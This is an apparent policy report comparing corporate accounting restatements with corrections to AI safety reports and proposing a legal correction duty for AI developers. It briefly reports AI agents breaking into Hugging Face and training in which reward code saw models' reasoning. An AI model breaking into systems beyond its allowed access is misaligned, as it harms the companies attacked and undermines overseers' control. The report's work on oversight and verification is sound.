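Competitors lose value as well. Between 1997 and 2002, 713 companies restated, and about 8,500 others were in the same industries. The competitors' shares fell by an average of 0.34% over the three days around the announcement. That is a small loss for each competitor, but there were about 12 of them for every restating company. If all the companies were the same size, the competitors' combined loss per restatement would be about 4% of one company's value, or nearly half of what the restating company itself lost.

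Investors might reasonably assume that companies in the same business make the same mistakes. AI developers share many tests, so a fault that one developer finds may well affect its rivals' reports too. If customers, like investors, trusted a developer less after a rival's correction, each developer would have a reason to check its rivals' figures, but also to hope that none of them admitted to a shared problem. Some customers might instead move to a rival, which would gain from the correction.

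### When the victims are outsiders

False accounts most directly harm investors, who can sell their shares. Share prices are much less useful as a check on a company when the people it harms have no dealings with it.

Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, found unusually clear evidence of this in Britain. Before about 2011, British financial regulators normally announced a case only after deciding the penalty. Shareholders also rarely sued, so investors learned of the misconduct and its full legal cost on the same day, without the years of hearings and lawsuits that complicate American cases.

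The researchers began with 341 announcements and discarded those about individuals, unlisted companies, cases that had leaked, and companies with other news at the time, leaving 40. Shares fell by an average of 1.68% over three days. The reputational loss, which excludes fines and compensation, was nearly nine times the size of the fines.

The fall came entirely from the 26 cases in which a company had wronged its customers or investors, for example by selling them unsuitable products. The average abnormal return in those cases was −2.62%. In the other 14, the company had harmed outsiders, for example by failing to guard against money laundering, and the average was +0.24%, which was not statistically different from zero. Smaller fines can't explain the difference, because companies that harmed outsiders were fined slightly more on average, relative to company value.

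With only 14 cases, a real fall of as much as 2% after harm to outsiders remains plausible. Putting back nearly all the discarded cases that involved listed companies, for a total of 80, shrank the fall after harm to customers and investors to 1.32%, which was still significant in only one of the two statistical tests. But research on environmental violations also finds no clear reputational loss, since expected legal costs can account for most of what polluters' shareholders lose.

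This matters for AI because the worst risks in a safety report, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, mostly fall on outsiders. A mistake about either could be extremely serious, yet the developer might lose little business. A column about the study, on the economics website VoxEU, concludes that regulators should impose much greater penalties when the victims are outsiders.

### Would a market punish an AI developer?

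A company's share price falls quickly when its accounts turn out to be wrong, because many investors own the shares and can sell them immediately. Investors also base their valuation directly on profit. If they pay 15 times a company's annual earnings, overstating earnings by $1 adds $15 to its value, and the correction removes that $15.

Share-price reactions are a poor model for a private AI developer. A small group of investors agrees on its value when it raises money, perhaps months after a correction. Those investors may also have seen confidential information that matters more to them than anything in a system card. A listed company's share price reacts within minutes, but for a company such as Alphabet, one model's safety is a small part of the business.

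Safety results don't enter valuations directly either. An investor can work out roughly what $1 of lost profit is worth, but no formula turns a hacking score of 45 into a share price. The investor would have to guess whether an error in the score will lead to lost sales, a delayed release or a lawsuit.

Companies also tell investors little about AI risks. The Social Science Research Council's *Quality over Quantity* (2025) covers 7,856 AI-related Form 8-K filings that 1,741 companies had made since November 2022. Almost all the filings were about commercial matters such as contracts and financial results. They rarely discussed risks, although the analysis of the text was not yet complete. The largest technology companies filed very few, with 14 from Amazon and 10 from Microsoft.

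The researchers proposed a new item on Form 8-K for AI incidents, modelled on the SEC's 2023 rule for cybersecurity incidents. A company would have to report an AI failure that had a meaningful effect on its operations, customers, legal compliance or results. This would help investors, but it might not cover a wrong safety report. If a developer discovered that a model's hacking score was 45, not the 12 it had reported, and nobody had yet misused the model, the error might not have affected the business.

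Most visible reactions to the corrections described earlier came from researchers and journalists. Redwood Research criticised Anthropic's training error, and Fortune questioned OpenAI about its changing figures. It is unclear whether any customer, investor, insurer or government changed its dealings with a developer because of a correction. Contracts and insurance terms are usually confidential, so such a change could easily go unnoticed.

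A developer could run something like an event study on its own sales by comparing daily use of a corrected model with use of similar models. The results would be hard to interpret, because developers release new models so often that customers might be leaving for a better one rather than over the correction.

### Corrections that make a model more valuable

Accounting errors usually make a company look better than it is. By the end of the period Scholz studied, nearly 90% of restatements reduced reported income. An error in a safety report can instead hide an ability that customers would pay for.

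Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, use a simple formula for the value of an AI investment to a buyer who dislikes uncertainty:

RAV = E(X) − λσ(X)

*E(X)* is the average return the buyer expects, *σ(X)* is how much the return might vary, and *λ* is how much the buyer dislikes that variation. The result, *RAV*, is the risk-adjusted value.

Suppose a bank wants a model to look for weaknesses in its software. It expects to gain $10 million, with a variation of $4 million, and its *λ* is 0.5, so the model is worth $8 million to the bank. The developer then corrects the hacking score from 12 to 45. The bank now expects to gain $14 million because the model will find more weaknesses, but the variation doubles to $8 million because a more capable model could also do more damage. The model is now worth $10 million to the bank, even though the correction showed that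 it is more dangerous to the public.

Tomei and colleagues acknowledge that the formula normally leaves out harm to anyone except the buyer. The bank might get a different answer if it counted the expected cost of attacks on other companies, but it has little reason to do so.

Different corrections would probably affect sales in different ways:

| What the correction shows | Effect on the risk to outsiders | Likely effect on sales |
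|---|---|---|
| The model is better at hacking | Higher | May rise, unless new safeguards make the model less useful |
| The model is slightly worse at web searches | None | May fall slightly |
| Its safeguards against biological weapons fail more often | Higher | Probably little change |
| Its written reasoning is a poor guide to its behaviour | Higher | May fall among customers who monitor it |

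A developer that cared only about sales would resist the second correction more than the first, although the second has nothing to do with safety. It might also announce the higher hacking score as an achievement and say little about the withdrawn risk conclusion.

### Procurement, insurance and civil penalties

If ordinary customers and investors won't punish a developer for a wrong safety report, others could. Tomei and colleagues argue that insurance, auditing, procurement and investors' checks can give developers a financial reason to reduce risk, but they don't claim that markets alone can protect the public.

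A large buyer, such as a government department, could use its contract to require a developer to report material errors in its safety reports promptly, and could withhold payment if the developer didn't. This would work for a private company as well as a listed one. A government also has more reason than a bank to care about attacks on outsiders, since it has to deal with the consequences.

Procurement can influence only developers that want the contract. A department that depends on one of a few leading models may also hesitate to enforce the terms. Withholding part of a payment is a more believable threat than cancelling the service.

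Insurers can act on errors that most customers would ignore. When they raised premiums on commercial buildings in areas prone to natural disasters, some owners fitted new roofs to get better terms. An insurer could charge a developer more if its safety reports often proved wrong, or refuse to cover harm from a fault the developer knew about and hid. But if it raised the premium after every correction, developers would stop looking for errors.

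If victims can't successfully sue the developer, the insurer won't have to pay them and has no reason to include their losses in the premium. It will also ignore losses above the policy's limit. Pricing is difficult because insurers can't easily see why a model fails. Many businesses also rely on the same few models, so one fault could produce thousands of claims at once.

Civil penalties don't require the victims to be customers or to win a claim, so they are best suited to the most dangerous errors. They can also outweigh the commercial benefit of a correction that reveals a model to be stronger than reported. The penalty has to reflect the chance of being caught. If a developer gains $20 million by hiding an error and has a one in four chance of being caught, a fine of less than $80 million still leaves it better off on average. California's current maximum of $1 million per violation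 is far below that.

A large fine for every error would discourage honest developers from correcting their reports. A regulator could keep the heaviest fines for concealment, which would roughly match how investors react more harshly to irregularities than to honest errors. To do that, it would need to find out when the developer first knew about the error.

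## What the number of restatements reveals about detection

A fall in the number of restatements may mean that companies make fewer errors, find fewer of them, or publish fewer of those they find. The count alone can't distinguish between these explanations, and researchers who have tried to estimate how many errors companies never find or never publish think the number is large. AI safety reports have the same problem, because the developer with the most corrections may be the one that checks its work most carefully.

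### One count and two very different systems

Srinivasan, Wahid and Yu (2014), in *Admitting Mistakes*, point out that a restatement takes two steps. Someone has to misstate the accounts, and then the company or its auditor has to find the misstatement and report it. It helps to split the second step in two:

restatements = errors made × share detected × share disclosed

Two hypothetical countries have 1,000 companies each. In the first, companies make few errors and find nearly all of them, while in the second they make eight times as many and find few.

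| | First country | Second country |
|---|---|---|
| Errors made | 50 | 400 |
| Share detected | 90% | 15% |
| Share of those disclosed | 80% | 60% |
| Restatements | 36 | 36 |
| Errors still in the accounts | 14 | 364 |

Anyone who saw only that each country had 36 restatements would think their accounts were equally reliable. If auditors in the second country improved and found 30% of errors, restatements would double to 72. Investors would be better informed, but a newspaper might well report the increase as an accounting crisis.

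### The US figures since 2001

Something like this probably happened in the United States. *2018 Financial Restatements* (Whalen and Tanona, 2019) reports 626 restatements in 2001, the year Enron collapsed, which was fewer than in any of the next fifteen years. Yet few people would now say that American companies' accounts were especially reliable in 2001.

The count then tripled to a peak of 1,868 in 2006. Companies had begun assessing their internal controls under Section 404 in late 2004, and many corrected their accounting for leases in 2005, so much of the peak probably came from old errors being discovered. The count fell to 830 by 2009, stayed close to that level until 2014, and then fell every year to 516 in 2018.

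Part of the decline in restatements happened because there were fewer companies to make mistakes, not because of any change in accounting. Whalen and Tanona also counted the companies that could have filed a restatement.

| | 2007 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restatements | 1,274 | 516 | −59% |
| Companies that could have filed one | 12,847 | 7,773 | −39% |
| Restatements per 100 companies | 9.9 | 6.6 | −33% |

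If companies had kept restating at the 2007 rate, there would have been only about 771 restatements in 2018, so the shrinking number of companies explains about two-thirds of the fall between 2007 and 2018. The drop of nearly 600 restatements between 2006 and 2007 happened far too quickly to be explained this way.

Big R restatements fell fastest, from 973 in 2005 to 119 in 2018. Little r restatements made up 74% of the 2018 total, excluding foreign companies that don't have to file non-reliance notices. A Center for Audit Quality study, as summarised by the law firm Mayer Brown, found 1,352 Big R and 4,441 little r restatements from 2013 to 2022. The Big R share fell from 28% to 18% over the first seven years, but had risen to 38% by 2022.

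The number of restatements has stayed low, except in 2021, when it was unusually high. Ideagen counted 477 in 2024 and 391 in 2025, the second-lowest total in its 20-year series. The lowest was in 2020.

### The surge of 2021

A special purpose acquisition company, or SPAC, is a shell that raises money from the public and then looks for a private business to buy. SPACs usually sell investors both shares and warrants, which give the holder the right to buy a share later at a fixed price. Many SPACs recorded their warrants as equity, so they never had to update the warrants' recorded value.

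In April 2021 the SEC's staff said in a statement that some common terms in SPAC warrants made them a liability. A company has to revalue such a liability every quarter and count the change as a profit or loss. Suppose a SPAC had issued warrants worth $8 million, and their value rose to $14 million. The correct treatment required it to report a $6 million loss that the old treatment left out, even though its cash had not changed.

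SPACs had copied the same terms and accounting from one another, so nearly all of them had to check their accounts at once. The Center for Audit Quality attributed 1,155 restatements to the statement and left them out of its study. Jenkins (2025), in *Restatements*, reports that restatements by the smallest class of listed companies rose by 451% in 2021, to 1,136. The warrants may not have been the only cause, since Ideagen's *Annual Report (Form 10-K) Restatements* also mentions new SEC guidance on shares that investors could redeem. Restatements by SPACs then fell quickly, to only 13 by 2025.

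The number of errors hardly changed in April 2021, but the share that companies detected rose from almost none to almost all because a regulator had told them where to look.

The Center for Audit Quality's *What ten years of restatement trends tell us* (2024) calls the episode narrow and technical, and arguably no sign that reporting or auditing had got worse. That is a fair reason to leave it out of a trend, but it is still troubling evidence about detection, because the accountants and auditors of hundreds of companies had missed the same problem. Arguably, the old treatment was a common reading of a difficult rule and became an error only when the SEC's staff disagreed with it, but the companies still had to correct accounts that investors had already used.

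### What Arthur Andersen's collapse exposed

To estimate how many misstatements stay hidden, researchers need a group of companies that suddenly came under much closer scrutiny than usual. The clients of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor and one of the world's five largest audit firms, became such a group when the firm collapsed. They all had to find a new auditor, and journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) were looking among them for the next Enron.

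Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, compared 353 of Andersen's former clients with 2,404 other large US companies. They counted misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. Their inference goes like this:

1. Assume that misconduct was equally common in both groups before Andersen collapsed.
2. Assume that the extra scrutiny exposed all the misconduct at Andersen's former clients. The rate there is then the true rate for both groups.
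3. The other companies had only ordinary scrutiny. Dividing the rate that came to light there by the true rate gives the share that people discover in normal times.

The rate of restatements that corrected more than a clerical mistake was 14.4% among Andersen's former clients and 4.9% among the others. The second rate is about 34% of the first, so roughly two-thirds of such misreporting would normally stay hidden.

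Dyck and colleagues repeated this for three other measures. They published the totals and the ratios, so readers can calculate the number of cases in each group.

| What came to light | Andersen's former clients (353) | Other companies (2,404) | Estimated share discovered in normal times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud that an auditor exposed | 7 | 14 | 29% |
| Restatement for more than a clerical error | 51 | 117 | 34% |
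| Securities fraud lawsuit | 15 | 48 | 47% |
| SEC accounting enforcement | 13 | 46 | 52% |

They trust the first two rows most, because a new auditor is well placed to find bad accounting but not, for example, a secret agreement to fix prices. Combining those rows gives their best estimate of the detection rate, 33%, with a plausible range of 24% to 45%. In an average year, about 3.4% of large companies were committing alleged securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing by 0.33 implies that about 10% were committing such fraud, detected or not. The same calculation for restatements gives 41%, although Dyck and colleagues warn that much of this misreporting may have been inconsequential.

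The 33% covers detection and disclosure together, since a misstatement that a company found and kept quiet about never entered the data.

### How far to trust the estimate

Some likely faults in this method would put the true share below a third. The new auditors surely missed some things. About a quarter of Andersen's clients kept the same audit partner, who had moved to another firm. If the extra scrutiny exposed only 80% of the misconduct, the best estimate would fall from 33% to about 27%. After Enron, auditors also checked other companies' accounts more carefully, so the "normal" companies were under more scrutiny than usual.

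Other faults would push the share up. The most obvious is that Andersen may have been a bad auditor whose clients had worse accounts to begin with. Dyck and colleagues tested this with eight measures covering 1998 to 2000 and found no statistically significant sign of it. But the restatement figures were 16.4% for Andersen's clients and 13.7% for the others. If that gap was not due to chance, the 34% estimate for restatements should be about 40%.

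A new auditor may also be too strict, because it has no reason to defend its predecessor's judgments. After Enron, new auditors also had good reason to insist on a restatement when in doubt. Some of the 51 restatements may have changed debatable choices that an ordinary auditor would have accepted. The method would then count similar choices at every other company as hidden misreporting.

Scrutiny may also have only brought forward discoveries that would have happened anyway. In that case, Andersen's former clients should have had fewer cases than other companies afterwards. Dyck and colleagues found that the two groups had similar rates of restatement and SEC enforcement from 2004 to 2006. However, Andersen's former clients still seemed to face more lawsuits, which may be chance but could mean that they were always more likely to be sued.

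Another problem is that the first row of the table depends on only seven companies. Leaving out communications and transport businesses raises its estimate from 29% to 59%. The estimate for restatements is much steadier, staying between 30% and 40% whichever industry or region is left out. The headline figure has also changed since an earlier draft, in which Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2014) estimated that only a quarter of frauds came to light and that one large company in seven was committing fraud.

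Most misreporting of this kind probably stayed hidden around 2001, though the share may not have been exactly two-thirds. The data predate the time when most of the Sarbanes-Oxley reforms took effect, so they can't show how much companies miss today.

The same thing happened on a smaller scale in 2024, when the SEC barred the audit firm BF Borgers and its clients had to find new auditors. According to Jenkins, these former clients filed 41 restatements that year, which was most of the increase from 2023.

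### Companies that seldom admit mistakes

Srinivasan and colleagues also looked for missing restatements, but among foreign companies listed in the US. These companies have to correct material errors under the same rules as American ones, but their home countries differ greatly in how well they enforce the law. The study covered companies from 51 countries between 2000 and 2010.

| Home country | Foreign companies restating in an average year | Similar US companies |
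|---|---|---|
| All countries | 4.7% | 7.3% |
| Strong rule of law | 5.0% | 7.2% |
| Weak rule of law | 4.2% | 7.5% |

Companies from countries with weak courts and regulators are unlikely to keep the most accurate accounts. To test this, the researchers compared restatements with weaknesses in companies' internal controls. If companies correct their errors honestly, those with weak controls should restate more often, because they make more mistakes. The researchers found this link among American companies and those from countries with a strong rule of law, but not among those from countries with a weak rule of law.

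The researchers concluded that these companies were failing to find or report their errors. They acknowledge that the test is limited because companies also have some choice about whether to report weak controls. A company that hides both its errors and its weak controls would make the pattern harder to see.

A later study, *Regulatory cooperation, enforcement, and accounting restatements of US-listed foreign firms*, used a different method. It examined what happened after companies' home countries joined an international agreement that helps securities regulators enforce the law across borders. It too attributes the low number of restatements to systematic underreporting, so a recent rise may be good news. Foreign companies filed 52 restatements in 2025, the most since 2007, while the overall total was falling.

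### Warnings that came too late

Section 404 was meant to alert investors to weak controls before an error emerged. *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (Rice and Weber, 2011) tested whether it did, using companies that had restated and were later known to have had a material weakness when they published the wrong figures. Only 32.4% had reported the weakness at the time. The rest had told investors that their controls were effective, and their auditors had failed to report the problem too. The share that reported a weakness fell over the years studied.

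The American Accounting Association describes similar research on 659 companies that restated between late 2004 and 2010. Of these, 134 had reported material weaknesses beforehand. Another 314 admitted to weak controls only when they restated, and the remaining 211 did not admit to any.

Hindsight makes these figures look somewhat worse than they are. Once a company has found an error, it can easily name the check that should have caught it, even if nobody could reasonably have seen the gap before. But Rice and Weber also found that incentives affected whether companies reported weaknesses. Companies were less likely to report one if they needed to raise money or paid their auditor large fees for other services, and more likely if they had recently changed their auditor or managers.

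A new auditor also seems to help find the errors themselves. The PCAOB's *Data Points* (2025) reports that 29% of companies with a Big R restatement had changed auditor in the previous year, compared with 11% of all companies. About 3% of companies have a Big R restatement in a typical year. Out of 1,000 companies, about 9 of the 110 with a new auditor would restate, compared with about 21 of the other 890. A company with a new auditor is therefore more than three times as likely to restate as one without.

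Dan Goelzer, a former PCAOB board member, gives the natural explanation in Dunshee (2025), *Changing Auditors?*, that a new firm takes a fresh look and has no incentive to overlook past mistakes. But the PCAOB's figures are weaker evidence than the Andersen case, because most of these companies weren't forced to switch. Existing trouble may have caused the change of auditor, since an auditor may resign because it suspects something is wrong, or an already worried board may hire a new one.

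### Why the number fell

The Center for Audit Quality, which represents audit firms, thinks that companies and auditors adapted well to new rules and that controls now catch errors sooner. Its evidence includes the length of time a restatement covers, which fell to a low of just over a year. The share of restatements that affected only unaudited quarterly figures had risen to 46% by 2022. Whalen and Tanona found a similar decline in the time covered over a longer span of years, from an average of 739 days in 2005 to 487 in 2018.

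These signs are encouraging, but like the number of restatements, they reflect only the errors that somebody found. The average restatement would also cover a shorter period if companies became worse at finding old, well-hidden errors.

Critics suspect that managers have become more willing to call an error immaterial. Given the generous judgments that the SEC's staff complained about, this probably explains part of the fall in Big R restatements, but it can't explain all of it. If companies had only relabelled Big R restatements as little r ones, the number of little r restatements would have risen. Instead, there were 344 in 2018, the lowest number since the SEC introduced the non-reliance notice. Companies might also have passed off little r errors as out-of-period adjustments, which aren't included in the count, but nobody has shown that this happened often enough to matter.

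Weak enforcement is a poor explanation for the decline in restatements, which began in 2006. Enforcement did not fall sharply until 2025, when SEC settlements in accounting and auditing cases dropped from $907 million to $31 million, according to Accounting Today, and the PCAOB completed 37 cases, down from 51. Before that, the PCAOB had been unusually severe. It imposed three-quarters of all the penalties in its 23-year history under Erica Williams, who led it from 2022 to 2025, when restatements were already rare.

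Restatements fell from 477 in 2024 to 391 in 2025. Former clients of BF Borgers had inflated the 2024 figure, and their absence could account for nearly half of the drop. Weaker enforcement could also have contributed, but it will take several more years to see whether companies now feel freer to leave errors uncorrected.

The best check on all these explanations is a measure that doesn't rely on companies to report themselves. Audit regulators re-examine a selection of audits each year. Ho reports in *Global Audit Regulators Report Slight Rise in Inspection Findings in 2025 Survey* that the worldwide share of inspected audits in which inspectors found at least one fault fell from 47% in 2014 to 26% in 2022, then rose to 35% by 2025. The fall suggests that auditing improved while restatements were declining. A fault in an audit doesn't necessarily mean that the accounts are wrong, and the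 survey covers many countries besides the US. Still, the later rise is a reason to doubt that the 391 restatements in 2025 show that accounts were better than ever.

Fewer companies and better accounts probably explain most of the long decline in restatements, and more lenient judgments about materiality probably explain some of the rest. The number of errors that remain hidden is much less certain, because nobody has repeated the Andersen comparison on a similar scale.

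### Counting corrections by AI developers

There is no reliable count of corrections to AI safety reports, and one would be easy to misread. Suppose two developers each publish 500 factual claims in a year. The first makes 20 errors, finds 15 and corrects them all in public. The second makes 50, finds 10 and publishes 5 of the corrections. The first developer published three times as many corrections but left only 5 errors in its reports, while the second left 45.

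OpenAI, for instance, could disclose that graders had seen its models' reasoning only because it had built a system to search for such cases.

A raw count would also penalize developers for publishing more. A system card with 300 test results has more results that might need correcting than one with 30, so the number of corrections per 100 results would be a fairer measure. One fault in a shared test could also produce dozens of corrections at once, much as the SPAC statement did. Those corrections should be grouped under a single cause, so that one bad answer key doesn't look like an industry-wide decline in standards.

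The most useful addition to a count of corrections would be how thoroughly the developer looked for errors. "We rechecked 200 results and corrected three errors" is much more informative than "We corrected three errors", which could describe almost any company. A developer should report how many results it rechecked even when it finds no errors.

### Who found the error, and how long it stood

Each correction should state who found the error. A developer's checks are probably working if its own staff or its evaluators find most errors, and probably aren't if journalists and rivals do. But outsiders can find errors only in what a developer lets them see. A secretive company could truthfully report that its own staff had found every known mistake, so who found the errors means little without a description of what outsiders could examine.

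How long an error stood is also informative, especially if the developer reports when it published the claim, when somebody first noticed the problem, and when it published the correction. A long gap between publication and discovery suggests poor detection, while a long gap between discovery and correction suggests that the developer was slow to investigate or reluctant to admit the mistake.

Averages of these intervals can mislead. Whalen and Tanona warn that their figure for how long companies take to reissue accounts would rise if they calculated it later, because the slowest cases were still unfinished. Averages for AI safety reports would have the same problem. A report published three months ago can't yet have an error that took a year to correct, so a developer's latest reports will seem to have the quickest corrections. It would be fairer to compare reports at the same age, for example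 by counting the errors people found within a year of publication.

### A second team

A developer could also run its own version of the Andersen experiment by having a second team repeat some of its evaluations. The team should choose the results at random, because the developer might pick those it was already sure of, and checking only suspicious results would exaggerate the number of errors.

Suppose the second team repeats 100 results and finds that 8 were wrong as first published, 2 of which the developer had already corrected. The estimated error rate is 8%, and the developer had detected and disclosed about a quarter of its errors. With only 8 errors, though, the true share could plausibly be from 3% to 65%. A single developer would need to recheck many more results, or combine several years of them, to get a useful figure.

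Two teams can also estimate how many errors both missed, the way biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose they check the same report separately. The first finds 20 errors and the second finds 15, of which 10 are the same. The second team therefore found half of the first team's errors. If it also found about half of the errors the first team missed, its 15 errors are about half of the total, so the total is about 30. Together the teams found 25, so about 5 remain.

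This works only if the teams search independently. If both use the same faulty tool, they will find the same easy errors and miss the same hard ones, so their results will agree closely and the estimate will be far too low. The second team should use different software where it can, and ideally come from another organisation. A developer that regularly changed its outside evaluator would get only some of the benefit of a new auditor, because its staff would know when the next change was due, whereas Andersen's clients had no warning.

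### Planted errors

The most direct way to test the reviewers is to plant errors for them to find. Before a safety report comes out, someone outside the review could change some figures in the draft, swap the name of a checkpoint, or break a tool in a copy of an evaluation. The reviewers would know that errors had been planted, but not where or how many.

Suppose reviewers catch 12 of 20 errors planted in a draft and also find 9 real ones. They seem to catch about 60% of errors, so the draft probably had about 15 real ones, of which about 6 remain. The developer can then decide whether to search further before publishing. It also has to remove all 20 planted errors, including the 8 the reviewers missed, so it needs to keep a careful list of them.

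The same method could test the checks on training. Staff could deliberately let the reward code see a model's reasoning in a small trial run and measure how long it takes someone to notice. That would be a better test than asking whether the company has a procedure for preventing such leaks.

Planted errors tend to be easier to find than real ones, because the person planting them has to think of them first. It is simple to invent a wrong number in a table, but nearly impossible to plant a subtle misunderstanding that the whole company shares, like the SPACs' treatment of their warrants. Developers could make the test more realistic by copying errors that they or their competitors have made. Even then, the 60% in the example would probably be too optimistic.

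Planted errors and a second team can't show whether a developer publishes the errors it finds. To measure that, an outsider would need access to the developer's internal records to compare the errors staff had logged with the published corrections. If staff had logged 40 material errors and the company had published corrections for 10 of them, the share disclosed would be 25%, however good its detection was. The developer could inflate that figure by telling staff to stop logging errors, so the outsider would also need to talk to the people who run the tests.

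## Designing a correction duty for AI developers

A correction duty would legally require a developer to correct a published safety report that proves materially wrong or incomplete. The duty's drafters have to decide what a developer must know before it applies and how long a report stays open to correction. They also have to decide who receives corrections, who checks them and who punishes a developer that ignores the duty.

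Existing law gives a reason for a correction duty. *Trust but Verify* (2026), the Carnegie Endowment's guide to putting California's SB 53 into practice, describes the law as a way to produce evidence about AI risks for later policies. Developers disclose the evidence, and government bodies can verify it. If a false report is left uncorrected, lawmakers may base the next law on it.

### Existing proposals

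*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed proposal for outside checks, proposes that independent auditors with access to confidential information verify what developers say about safety and security. Each finding would list the assumptions it depends on, such as the model version and its safeguards, and would lapse automatically if one of them failed. A finding that a model was below a threshold for hacking ability would therefore lapse as soon as the test tool turned out to be broken, even if nobody at the company wanted to withdraw it.

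This would bind only developers that agreed to an audit or were required to have one by a law or a large customer. It would also cancel the auditor's finding without necessarily correcting the developer's own report.

*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes using securities law instead. Companies would report AI incidents under the Form 8-K item described earlier, and their annual reports would include a section on how they test and oversee AI. Both requirements would apply only to companies that report to the SEC. In 2012, Congress made reporting easier to avoid by raising the number of shareholders at which a company must register from 500 to 2,000. An investment vehicle that pools many people's money counts as one shareholder, and employees paid in shares don't count at all. Strauss and colleagues would count the investors behind each vehicle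 and limit how much a company can raise privately, for example to $1 billion over its lifetime.

Anthropic would no longer need such a change to come under the rule. It filed to go public in October 2026, according to Zvi's *AI #192*, and *AI #195* reported its share offering in November. Without the change, the rule would still not cover a developer that stayed private.

Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, are concerned with systems that change after the developer has published its report. They propose three triggers:

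- **A large change in ability or refusals** would require the developer to evaluate the model again. So would a new dangerous ability.
- **A measurable drift in behaviour** across a large set of prompts would require it to update the documents.
- **A change to a component around the model**, such as a safety filter or the hidden instructions it receives, would require an entry in a log.

These triggers are designed to fit EU law and are meant mainly for models that a developer runs on its own systems. They would help with a report that has gone out of date, but not with one that was wrong from the start about a model that never changed.

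Other proposals are voluntary formats. *EvalCards* (2025) proposes that every report come with a form for challenging its claims, a named team to answer challenges, and published deadlines. If the developer confirmed a fault, it would have to correct the report or do more testing.

| Proposal | Whom it would bind | Would an old error have to be corrected if nobody had misused the model? |
|---|---|---|
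| Brundage and colleagues | Developers that accept or need an audit | The audit finding would lapse, but the report might not change |
| Strauss and colleagues | Companies that report to the SEC | Only if the error affected the business |
| Abraham and Bucknall | Mainly providers of hosted models in the EU | Only if the system had also changed |
| *EvalCards* | Developers that adopt the format | Yes, or they would test further, after confirming the fault |

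Members of Congress have proposed mandatory rules too. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the FRONTIER Act would create a public register of large developers and give them 72 hours to report critical safety incidents. But in November 2026, Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* reported that none of the bipartisan federal proposals for audits and incident reports had become law.

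### What the developer has to know

A duty based on actual knowledge is the easiest to enforce. It begins when responsible staff learn of the error, which a regulator can often prove from emails and meeting notes. However, it gives developers a reason not to look for errors. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research which found that the system of oversight in Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts. An AI developer could similarly avoid learning of errors by never asking anyone to read complaints.

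A stricter rule would start when a reasonable check would have found the error. The three-year period in the SEC's clawback rule can already run from the date when a company reasonably should have concluded that it had to restate. American negligence law has a similar idea. Kierans and colleagues describe a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat at fault for having no working radio receiver. Going without one was common practice, but a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo.

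By the same reasoning, a developer couldn't excuse skipping a check by showing that its competitors skipped it too. Redwood Research guessed that a few hours of sampling would have exposed Anthropic's larger training error. If so, the check would have taken very little work relative to the number of people relying on the affected models.

"Reasonable" is vague, so the rule should name the warning signs that oblige a developer to look:

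- someone outside the company sends a specific complaint with evidence
- the people who maintain a shared test announce a fault in it
- the developer finds the same kind of error in another report
- an unchanged model gets a result that is hard to reconcile with the published one

The rule could give a developer 30 days after a warning sign to decide whether readers should stop relying on the report. If they should, the developer would have four business days to tell them. Item 4.02 of the SEC's Form 8-K sets a deadline for telling readers but none for deciding. Thirty days may be too short to rerun a difficult test, but a developer can withdraw a conclusion before it knows the correct score.

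### How long a report stays open to correction

The SEC's clawback rule covers three financial years. A fixed period is simple, but some models disappear within months and others stay in use long after their developer has retired them. Abraham and Bucknall report that Amazon's cloud service listed Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days after Anthropic stopped offering it directly on 20 April 2026, and served a model from the Canadian developer Cohere for 11 months after Cohere had retired it.

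A better rule would keep the duty to correct a report in force for as long as the developer or a commercial partner offered the model, and for as long as a later report relied on the original report. Open models need a different limit because people can keep running their own copies forever. The developer could have a full duty to correct the report for five years after it last released the model, and afterwards only a duty to warn readers about errors it knew of.

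The rule can work only if people can tell which model a report describes. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that offer their own models through an API, which lets other software use them. None gave outsiders a way to confirm that they were using the model described in the safety report. Anthropic came closest by naming the exact version it had tested, though some of the scores for dangerous abilities in its Claude Opus 4.7 system card were the highest achieved by any of several internal versions.

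Whether testers can check that a model has not changed is mostly up to its developer. Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, identifies each version by a code calculated from its contents, so a tester can later check that nothing has changed. A correction duty should require every report to name a fixed version of the model, even if full verification is harder when the model is secret.

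### Who receives and checks corrections

The best place to file corrections would be a public register run by a government agency. SEC filings reach investors, but customers and researchers rarely read them, and privately held developers don't make them. The offices that collect incident reports aren't an obvious choice either. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, California officials said this fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. A wrong test score would be even less likely to meet that threshold.

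The register could also alert other developers. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* describes a proposed Disclosure Coordination Center, a public clearinghouse for known flaws and developers' efforts to address them. It would be useful because a flaw in one model often exists in others. A fault in a shared test can also affect several developers' reports, and the clearinghouse could contact every developer that had cited that test.

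Someone independent then needs to check the correction. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits. At the first level, auditors spend a few weeks on one system and rely mostly on what the company tells them. At the second, they spend months gathering direct evidence and confirm that the model they examined is the one in use. The third and fourth levels should detect increasingly sophisticated deception, but aren't yet feasible.

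A correction needs the second kind of evidence, but only about one result. The checker should repeat the corrected test, inspect the original transcripts, and find out when staff first raised the problem. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a full audit at the second level would cost $1 million or more. Checking one correction should cost much less.

Outside evaluators who already work inside the company could check corrections quickly. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving outside evaluators permanent access to verify safety measures, as Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports. But an evaluator that approved the original report may not want to find fault with it, so a different one should check any correction that changes a risk conclusion.

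AI auditors also need oversight. Brundage and colleagues want a body modelled on the PCAOB that would set standards for AI auditors and could withdraw their credentials. The FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, report every year on whether AI auditors were still independent of the industry.

### Who enforces the duty

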